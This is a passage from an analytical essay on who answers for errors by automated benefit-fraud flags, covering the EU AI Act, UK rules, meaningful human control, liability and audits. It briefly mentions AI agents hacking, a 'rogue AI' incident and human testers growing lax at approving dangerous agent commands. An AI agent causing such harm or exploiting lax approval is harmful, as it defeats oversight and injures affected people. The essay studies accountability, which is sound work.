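Suppose the agency makes one manager responsible for comparing every flag with a second payroll record. She lets the comparison lapse in March, and by luck every flag that month is correct. She is still at fault, and an auditor could discover the lapse in April. If a false flag gets through in May, the claimant's lawyer doesn't have to work out how much of the loss came from the matching rule, the payroll data or the caseworker's click before showing that the manager failed in her duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a liability scheme, by contrast, leaves risky behaviour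 unpunished unless somebody can prove harm.

### Which gaps this can close

Assigning the duties in advance closes Collins's duty gap almost by definition, because an obligation that belonged to nobody now has an owner. It only partly closes the active responsibility gap. If a vendor engineer's job description makes claimants her concern, she can't say she never thought of them that way, but the description can't give her the means or the will to act. Public accountability improves if the person who owes the explanation also has the records.

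Naming a responsible party in advance doesn't close the gap that the logicians describe, because a correction needs both the vendor and the agency, and neither can guarantee it alone. But a vendor that agreed to write the patch and didn't can no longer excuse itself by saying the agency might not have installed it, because the vendor has broken its agreement either way.

Assigning duties in advance doesn't resolve the case of the freak mix-up. If everybody did their duty and the software still confused the two women, nobody has failed, and people who felt that someone owed the claimant more than an explanation will still feel that way. Naming someone in advance also can't make the blame for skipping one comparison proportionate to the loss of a home.

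How many such cases remain depends on how demanding the duties are, and therefore on who writes them. In 2016 the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued that society can accept accidents for which nobody is culpable if the technology reduces the risk to each person involved and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that engineers would decide what is feasible, and so in effect whether engineers are to blame. For a similar reason, courts hearing medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of good practice. The vendor shouldn't be the only one to decide how much testing its matching rule needs.

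### Vendor and deployer under the AI Act

Existing models name very different parties.

| Model | Who holds the duty | What the holder must do | What it means for the person at the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The vendor and the deployer, as organisations | The vendor makes oversight possible; the deployer staffs it | Must have competence, training, authority and support |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | One authorised company | Answer for how the vehicle drives | Immune from driving offences while the system drives |
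| Britain's senior managers regime | A named executive | Take reasonable steps in her own area | No new protection, but a boss with more reason to help |
| Meaningful human control | At least one person in design or use | Understand the system and accept the role | Is in control only with real information and options |

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the vendor of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. The vendor can build these measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to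 help make decisions about them. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the EU's register.

If the matching system counted as high-risk AI, both organisations in the claimant's case would probably have broken these rules before she lost any money. The vendor's screen gave the caseworker nothing to interpret, and the agency gave him too little time. But the old misunderstanding could still arise under the two articles, because neither specifies how long a check should take and Article 26 leaves the agency free to organise its own staff. The vendor could specify that "a trained person reviews each flag", the agency could assign one, and each would have a document showing it had done its part.

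A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. Agent Liability EU's *The Act* lists three triggers: substantially modifying the system, selling or using it under one's own name, and using it for a purpose the vendor didn't intend. An agency that adjusted the matching rule to catch more fraud might take over the vendor's duties without realising it if the change counted as substantial. The original vendor would have to share information with the agency but could still protect its own trade secrets.

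None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance harder than expected. The amendment also weakened a general duty on training, so organisations must take measures to help their staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

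### One company for each self-driving car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a single company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answer for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. This is usually the manufacturer or the software developer. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They still need insurance and a seat belt, and they must take over when the car signals them to. The signal has to be noticeable and leave enough time to respond, and the immunity ends only when that time has run out.

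This is almost the opposite of a moral crumple zone. Under the British rules, a company couldn't rely on an unannounced handover like Uber's in Tempe. The Act would not have protected Vasquez, though, because she was supervising a test car and the immunity covers only authorised vehicles. It is too early to judge the results, since the government says it aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

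The scheme depends on it being clear at any moment whether the car or the person is driving. The caseworker and the software, by contrast, share every decision, so there is never a time when the software alone is in charge and he could be immune. To copy the Act, the agency would have to let the software decide the simple cases, with an organisation responsible for them, and have it hand the doubtful ones to the caseworker with enough time and information to judge them himself.

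Under the Act, authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Reed and colleagues suggest that AI in general should similarly perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. In a benefits office, the result depends on what that person is able to check. The vendor's rule would pass if the clerk could compare only names and birth dates, because she would have confused the two women as well, but it would fail if she were allowed to phone the claimant.

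### Named managers in British finance

Britain's financial regulators attach duties to individuals because a company can pay a fine without establishing which of its managers should have acted. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a response to the financial crisis, began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most of the industry. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in her area, the regulators can penalise her for not taking the steps they could reasonably expect of someone in her position.

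A case at the bank TSB closely resembles the relationship between a vendor and a deployer. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built and run by Sabis, a company in the same banking group. Many customers had trouble using their accounts for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised Sabis adequately, including checking whether Sabis was ready. The rule he broke concerned his own conduct, so the regulator did not have to decide what share of the breakdown he had caused. He was also senior enough to demand better evidence from Sabis, unlike a caseworker in a similar position.

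The evidence that the regime changes behaviour is encouraging but weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated it in 2020, most of the firms and senior managers it surveyed reported improvements. But they were answering their own regulator, and there was no group of similar banks outside the regime to compare them with. Fines on senior managers have been rare, which could mean that managers now take more care or that cases against individuals are hard to prove.

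AI makes the regime harder to apply. Reed and colleagues quote the Mills Review, a 2026 report for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who was in fact responsible for the outcomes of AI decisions. A manager could argue that no reasonable step would have prevented what an unpredictable system did. The best reply is probably that choosing to use such a system and setting its limits were steps within her control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make the same argument about a manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

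Financial rules also reach vendors indirectly. The FCA requires firms that outsource services to ensure that suppliers disclose problems that could affect their work, cooperate with the regulator, and give access to their data and premises. According to Reed and colleagues, suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. A regulator of public benefits could require the same of agencies, so that none would have to negotiate for these terms alone. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of AI agents to resist such terms, because nobody can predict well enough what the agents will do.

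### Meaningful human control

A law can name someone as responsible who never had real control. Meaningful human control is a philosophical account of what real control requires. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments agreed that people should keep such control but not on what it meant.

As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue, it isn't enough for a person to be present, or even to have some influence on the result. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on has both. They build on a theory by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control what they do if they act on a process of their own that responds to reasons. For an autonomous system, this leads to two necessary conditions:

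1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
2. **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person along the chain of design and use.

In his later paper with Mecacci, Santoni de Sio says tracing requires that person to know enough about what the system can and can't do, to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible, and to be capable of fulfilling that role.

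The claimant's case fails both conditions. The agency had a good reason to keep paying her, because the earnings were another woman's, but nothing in the chain would have responded to that reason. The "system" here includes people as well as software, so a phone call from the caseworker would have been enough. Tracing fails because the vendor's engineers know how the rule goes wrong but don't see themselves as answerable to claimants, while the caseworker feels answerable but doesn't know how the rule goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the same split in self-driving cars, where designers may have the skill to prevent a crash but lack the motivation, while drivers may have the motivation but lack the skill.

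The account is more useful for detecting a bad arrangement than for choosing a good one. Tracing requires at least one suitable person but doesn't specify who. Tracking requires someone to decide whose reasons are relevant. For example, a system that stops payments quickly may respond very well to a finance director's wish to save money. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would start by mapping everyone who designs, regulates, controls or uses the system. For the crash in Tempe, their map includes Uber, which wanted to test unfinished technology, and Arizona's authorities, who wanted to attract technology companies. The map helps an inquiry look beyond Vasquez but doesn't settle how much each party should answer for.

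### Agents and software specifications

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, combines several of these ideas. It advises organisations to limit beforehand what an agent can do and which data it can reach, to allocate responsibilities internally and with suppliers, and to choose the important points at which a person must approve the agent's actions. It also recommends testing and monitoring the agent and giving users enough information and training.

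Requiring approval for only a few important actions is sensible, given how rarely Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command after a long run of harmless ones. Limiting the agent's powers matters even more, because a limit works when nobody is watching. Reed and colleagues argue that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions isn't enough without technical restrictions on what it may do. But Singapore's framework is voluntary, so ignoring it breaches no obligation unless a contract or a regulator adopts it.

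Such guidance still has to become something a programmer can build. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, propose a method for doing this before anyone writes the code. An analyst lists what the software will do and what role each person has, looks for places where responsibility and actual control don't match, and writes a requirement to close each gap. The results go into a table that preserves the reasoning. For the benefits system, one row could look like this:

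| Software's behaviour | Person's role | Gap | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces a match to a score and one line of text | The caseworker approves or dismisses it | He has to judge a match he can't see | The screen shows both payroll records, and "approve" stays off until he opens them |

The agency can test this requirement before it pays for the software, unlike a promise of human review. Mao and colleagues compared their method with an existing one that derives requirements from a project's goals. Experts rated the new method's documents higher on average on six of seven quality measures. Most participants were students, though, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real industrial project. Better documents may also make no difference to claimants if the agency then sets a quota of 600 flags a day.

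### A responsibility table for the benefits case

The agency and the vendor could divide the four duties as follows.

| Duty | Vendor | Agency | Reviewer | Regulator | Who answers, and what they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | Measures how long a proper check takes | Limits the flags per day and gives a month's notice | Reports when time runs out | Sets a minimum notice period | The agency, through a manager who can hire staff or cut the number of flags |
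| Verification | Shows both payroll records and any warning of a weak match | Allows six minutes per flag | Compares the records, and holds the case if unsure | Plants flags that it knows are false | The reviewer, who needs the six minutes, both records and the freedom to refuse |
| Evidence preservation | Records each flag, the rule behind it and what the screen showed | Sends receipts, and passes on complaints the same day | Notes his reason for each approval | Keeps a copy of the latest log fingerprint | The vendor, which needs the receipts and the complaints |
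| Correction | Lists similar flags and repairs the rule | Restarts payments and finds the other families | Reports errors he notices | Can order the agency to stop using the rule | The agency, through a manager who can switch the rule off and approve repayments |

Several parties have work to do in each row, but only one has to answer if the work as a whole doesn't get done. If two had to answer, each might again assume the other was dealing with it. The other parties are still at fault if they neglect their own tasks.

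Making the caseworker answer for verification is the riskiest choice in the table, and it is fair only if he has everything in the last column. If he has only 48 seconds and one line of text, the duty should pass to the manager who set his workload. If the screen hid a warning, the duty should pass to the vendor. The contract and his job description need to specify these transfers beforehand, because otherwise he would have to argue for them after a family had lost its rent.

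The regulator's job is to check that every duty has an owner with the means to perform it, not to answer for any row itself, since it hears of individual cases too late. Duties may lack a clear owner even where the law requires firms to assess their risks. Reed and colleagues cite a review by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, of the first year of risk assessments under the country's online safety law. The review found that many firms had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment.

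### Scapegoats, checklists and unlisted risks

Naming people in advance can make it easier to blame the wrong person. Advisers in Poland's job centres had formal authority over an algorithm, but some of their managers forbade them to override it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* reports that companies asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart shows whom to blame, but not whether that person has time to oversee the system.

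Supporters can reply that the assignment isn't valid without the means to carry it out. Article 26 makes authority and support part of the deployer's duty, so an overseer's lack of power is evidence against the employer. This is a good argument in court, but it comes late, and a caseworker is unlikely to report his own agency to a regulator. An auditor could instead ask when the named person last stopped something, and what happened to that person afterwards. If the person has never stopped anything, there may have been no need to, but the auditor should look more closely.

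Lists of duties also encourage box-ticking. Reed and colleagues argue that a regulator can confirm that a firm tested its system or filed a report without judging whether the test was any good. They read most of Article 26 as requiring a deployer to have a monitoring system, not to prevent the harm. They also argue that firms have an incentive not to monitor closely. A firm that does will find problems that it then has to act on, and the findings may count against it with several regulators at once, while a firm that hardly looks can plausibly claim that it didn't know.

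Duties assigned in advance can remove that last excuse, because failing to look becomes a breach. This works only if the duty is specific enough to show when someone has failed to meet it. An agency can easily claim to "ensure effective oversight", but having to report each month how many of twenty planted false flags the caseworkers caught would expose poor oversight. The agency could still get around this by choosing very obvious fakes, so the table assigns the planting to the regulator.

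No list covers everything. Reed and colleagues complain that deepfakes did not fit neatly into the AI Act's high-risk categories. The 2026 amendment added a ban on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, two years after the original law. An agency's own table will have similar gaps. None of its rows would have led anyone to notice that the vendor's rule conflicted with the supplier's data over blank postcodes.

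A general duty can cover some of what the list misses. Under European data protection law, an organisation is responsible for its use of personal data whatever its software did. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated score that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that it had poorly understood the model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this and held the authority responsible because it had chosen to use the system and act on its output. In practice such duties are less strict than they look, since regulators tend to be more lenient with organisations that followed official guidance.

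The benefits agency could add a row to its table for risks that no other row covers. Whoever notices such a risk would have to tell the agency, and a named manager would answer for it from that day. The vendor's engineers would be the most likely to notice, but they might hesitate to report a fault in their own product if the company faced no consequences for keeping quiet.

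## Do liability and independent audits make parties do their part?

If the vendor had to pay each time its rule wrongly stopped a woman's money, its managers would want to hear about faults early. The strength of that incentive depends on the liability standard and on how often anyone discovers the errors.

Suppose the claimant lost her home and her losses total £10,000. A court finds the vendor 70 per cent at fault for selling a rule it knew to be unreliable. It assigns the other 30 per cent to the agency's side because the caseworker had time to read her letter but didn't.

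Under fault liability, a party pays only if it was careless or meant to do harm. Under strict liability, it pays for certain kinds of harm no matter how careful it was. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for harm caused by another's fault, even if the first party did nothing wrong. Usually, an employer pays for harm an employee caused while doing their job.

When more than one party is liable, the law must also determine how much the claimant can collect from each. If their liability is several, each owes only its own share. If it is joint and several, she can collect the full £10,000 from either of them, but no more than that in total, and a party that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the other.

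| Rule | Both at fault, vendor can pay | Both at fault, vendor has no money or insurance | Nobody at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, several | Vendor £7,000, agency £3,000 | Agency £3,000, claimant loses £7,000 | Claimant loses £10,000 |
| Fault, joint and several | Vendor £7,000, agency £3,000 in the end | Agency £10,000 | Claimant loses £10,000 |
| Strict, vendor only | Vendor £10,000 | Claimant loses £10,000 | Vendor £10,000 |
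| Strict, agency only | Agency £10,000 | Agency £10,000 | Agency £10,000 |

The two strict-liability rows assume she has no other claim. But strict liability usually comes on top of fault liability, so if a strictly liable vendor went bankrupt, she could still sue the agency over the unread letter.

In the first two rows, the agency owes money only because of vicarious liability. The caseworker was the careless one, and without this rule she would have to collect from him. The rule doesn't normally make the agency pay for the vendor's fault, because the vendor is an independent business, not an employee. Financially, vicarious liability is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the employer pays for the employee's mistake.

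### What each rule rewards

Suppose that comparing each flag with a second payroll record costs £6 and prevents one £10,000 loss in every thousand flags. The comparison saves an average of £10 per flag, so it is worth doing. A party that would bear the whole loss has a reason to pay for it. An agency that expects to owe 30 per cent would save only £3 per flag, so it has no financial reason to pay. But if the agency expects a court to find the vendor blameless, it would owe the whole loss and should pay for the comparison. Joint and several liability also gives the agency a reason to pay when the vendor is close to bankruptcy, because the agency may have to cover the vendor's share. That risk also gives it a reason to check the vendor's accounts before signing a contract.

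| Rule | Checking | Recording | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, several | As much as a court would expect of that party | Useful to a careful party, dangerous to a careless one | A complaint on file makes the next error hard to excuse |
| Fault, joint and several | The same, plus some checking of the other party | Each needs records to recover what it overpaid | Each has a reason to press the other |
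| Strict | Any check that costs less than the harm it prevents | Less to hide about carelessness, but still a reason to hide defects | Every repeat costs the same again |
| Vicarious | The employer gains by giving staff time to check | The employer wants to know what its staff did | The employer gains by fixing the workload, or by blaming the employee |

The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that fault liability gives a careful firm no reason to do less of a risky activity. A vendor that has tested its rule as carefully as a court would require can sell it to a hundred agencies, including some whose records are poorly suited to it, and owe nothing for the errors. Under strict liability, the vendor would pay for those errors, so it would choose its customers more carefully.

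All these incentives shrink if few people claim. If one family in twenty does, as in the earlier estimate of appeals, even a party that owes the whole loss expects to pay only 50p per flag, so the £6 comparison looks like a waste of money. Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky argued in 1998 that courts should multiply damages to make up for cases in which the party at fault escapes liability. Here, each family that sued would receive £200,000. American juries sometimes award punitive damages on that scale, but neither an agency nor a claimant can count on it.

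The evidence that liability makes people careful is mixed even for car drivers, where there is plenty of data. Some American states adopted no-fault insurance, which limits injured people's right to sue the other driver. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that these laws led to more traffic deaths, whereas David Loughran, in a 2001 study for RAND, had found no effect on fatal accidents. Liability may matter more to companies, because they probably calculate more than drivers do and don't risk being injured themselves, but this is a guess.

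### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union applies strict liability to products, and its new Product Liability Directive extends this to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not show that anyone was careless. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), software counts as a product however its maker supplies it, including as an online service. The vendor's fixed matching rule is software even if it does not count as AI.

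The injured person can sue the manufacturer, which includes the provider of an AI system. A company that puts its own brand on a product or substantially modifies it before reselling it also counts as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable too. If there is neither, the firm that stores and ships the product is liable. Distributors and some online platforms become liable mainly by failing to name a supplier within a month. A manufacturer can't defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update, or the lack of a safety update, within its control.

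The claimant would still get nothing for her rent, because the directive does not cover lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses. Eversheds Sutherland note that injury now includes medically recognised psychological harm, so she might have a claim if the eviction had made her clinically depressed.

She would also need her country to have passed a law implementing the directive, because a directive alone doesn't let one private party sue another. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Germany was well advanced in passing one in late October and that Spain was at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that the Irish government had still not published a draft by 4 December.

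The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have suited her better. It would have made ordinary fault claims over AI easier to prove, including claims for lost money where national law allows them. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps its withdrawal left and the case for a new proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

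Italy has acted alone on AI liability. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets courts presume an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise, and lets the person harmed sue the defendant's insurer directly. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to bring software under strict product liability, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

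Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out roughly what Air Canada argued about its chatbot. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes the former Federal Trade Commission official Aaron Rieke making the same point to companies: "The lawyers aren’t coming for the model; they’re coming for your company." Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the loss, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was also at fault, and the claimant still has to find a legal basis for her claim.

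There is no federal statute in the United States on liability for AI agents. On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out what it would do:

- An operator would be liable under the federal hacking law if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
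- A developer would be liable, criminally as well as in damages, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place.
- Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop either of them.

The bill would impose liability only for fault, despite Hawley's comparison with faulty products, and it covers only hacking. As of 18 November it had not become law, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists it among several bills for the next Congress to consider. Unless it passes before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. At a Senate hearing, Hawley predicted that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability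 Rules*.

### Paying without being to blame

Under strict liability, the vendor in the freak mix-up would have to pay the claimant £10,000 even though it had done nothing wrong. That payment may not close the responsibility gap.

Daniela Glavaničová and Matteo Pascucci proposed in 2022 that manufacturers be vicariously liable when AI machines with design defects cause harm. A narrow version of their proposal would fit existing law, and a broader one would need new law. They suggested that the idea also helps with the gap in moral responsibility.

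The usual objection, which also applies to List's second-best solution, is that moral responsibility stays unassigned. When a delivery firm pays for its driver's carelessness, the driver is still to blame, even though the firm's owner wasn't careless. But if the firm pays for harm caused by software that nobody could have made safer, nobody is to blame.

Strict liability still provides some of what people want from responsibility. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, Pettit distinguishes being a proper target of blame from being the one who "carries the can", and both from being punished or fined to improve future conduct. A strictly liable vendor carries the can and has a reason to do better. Its liability doesn't mean it is to blame, and if it took every reasonable care, it may not be.

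The bigger worry is that payment can replace an explanation. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by 52 attorneys general that its platforms had harmed children. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion while denying the allegations and admitting no wrongdoing. A claimant who accepts £10,000 on similar terms can pay her rent but may never learn why the system confused her with another woman. Compensation and answerability need separate rules if she is to get both.

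### When the payer can't or won't pay

Strict liability can deter useful products. Suppose clerks working alone would wrongly cut off eight families in every thousand cases, and software reduces that to five. If the vendor is strictly liable for £10,000 per family, it owes £50,000 per thousand cases, and nobody pays it for the three families it spared. If it can't recover the money through its price, it may stop selling, and the agency will go back to clerks who make more mistakes. This happens because someone is liable for the software's errors but nobody is liable for the clerks'. If the agency were strictly liable for every wrongful cut, whether clerks or software caused it, it would owe £80,000 with the clerks and £50,000 with the software, and would choose the software.

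An SC Media opinion column on AI accountability favours a fault rule for vendors because no model can be secured against every misuse, and requiring that would keep every model off the market. Under this rule, vendors would still be accountable for failures they could foresee and chose to ignore. The EU directive partly addresses the same concern by letting a manufacturer escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence in limited circumstances.

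Vendors will also pass on what they can of the cost of liability. If a vendor owes £10,000 for one flag in a thousand, it might add £10 to the price of each flag. The agency would then be paying a cost that families bore before. Fixed costs are harder on small organisations. An audit that costs £40,000 adds 40p per flag for an agency with 100,000 flags a year, and £20 for a council with 2,000. One audit of the vendor's product for all its customers would be cheaper, but it would miss faults that appear only with one customer's data, like the conflict over blank postcodes.

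Insurance is meant to ensure that there is money to pay claims. It can also improve conduct. The SC Media column notes that insurers spread the use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) by making it a condition of cyber insurance. They could also set conditions for checkpoints, such as giving a caseworker six minutes per flag. But insurers may prefer not to cover AI at all. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. If a small vendor's policy has such an exclusion, the claimant again faces the risk that the vendor can't pay, as shown in the insolvency column of the first table.

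Lawmakers could require liability insurance for automated decisions, as they do for cars. The panel that Keith reports on discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund in return for a cap on their liability. That makes sense for rare catastrophes, but wrongful benefit cuts are common and fairly small, so an insurer could price them from a few years of records if the vendor and the agency kept them.

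### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit can find the 19 out of 20 families who never make a claim. Several American measures rely on outside checks, mostly of companies that build the most advanced models.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker draft that Anthropic circulated. Under that draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could then ask a court to block a model, but only if there was a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,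 or $1 billion in damage, from one of a few specified causes. After criticism, Anthropic said it would reconsider those thresholds.

Leading AI executives also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Schildkraut (2026), in *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care*, still raises the possibility that the accord will change what courts expect of a careful company. A signatory that skipped its audit would then find it harder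 to argue that no company does audits.

An audit's effect depends a great deal on who hires the auditor. The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to commission audits of their emissions and chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, measured some of the emissions again, and later paid more for accurate reports. Auditors in this group were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

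The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Chimney smoke is also easier to measure again than the quality of a caseworker's judgment. An auditor of benefit decisions could approximate a second measurement by phoning the claimants in a random sample of approved flags.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, but each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Because of that discretion, they couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

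| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the audited firm can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | The auditor's next job |
| Gujarat, experiment | Chance | A central fund | Little, since someone may measure again |
| New York hiring tools | The employer or its vendor | The employer or its vendor | Whether the law applies to its tool |
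| Investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | No fee, but free use of a model | The questions, the data and the removal of non-public details |

A register like California's would help an agency find an auditor but would not change anything in the third column. The Gujarat result suggests that the benefits regulator should pick the auditor, pay it from a levy on agencies and vendors, and occasionally send a second auditor to repeat the work.

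In most of these arrangements, managers can read even a truthful audit and carry on as before. Meta's settlement is a little different because its independent auditor will assess whether the company keeps promises it made to end a lawsuit, which gives the attorneys general a reason to read the results. The benefits agency could similarly agree in advance that if an audit finds that more than, say, one cut in a hundred was wrongful, benefit payments will continue until the vendor has repaired the rule. The manager responsible for correction would then need a very good reason to keep using the rule.
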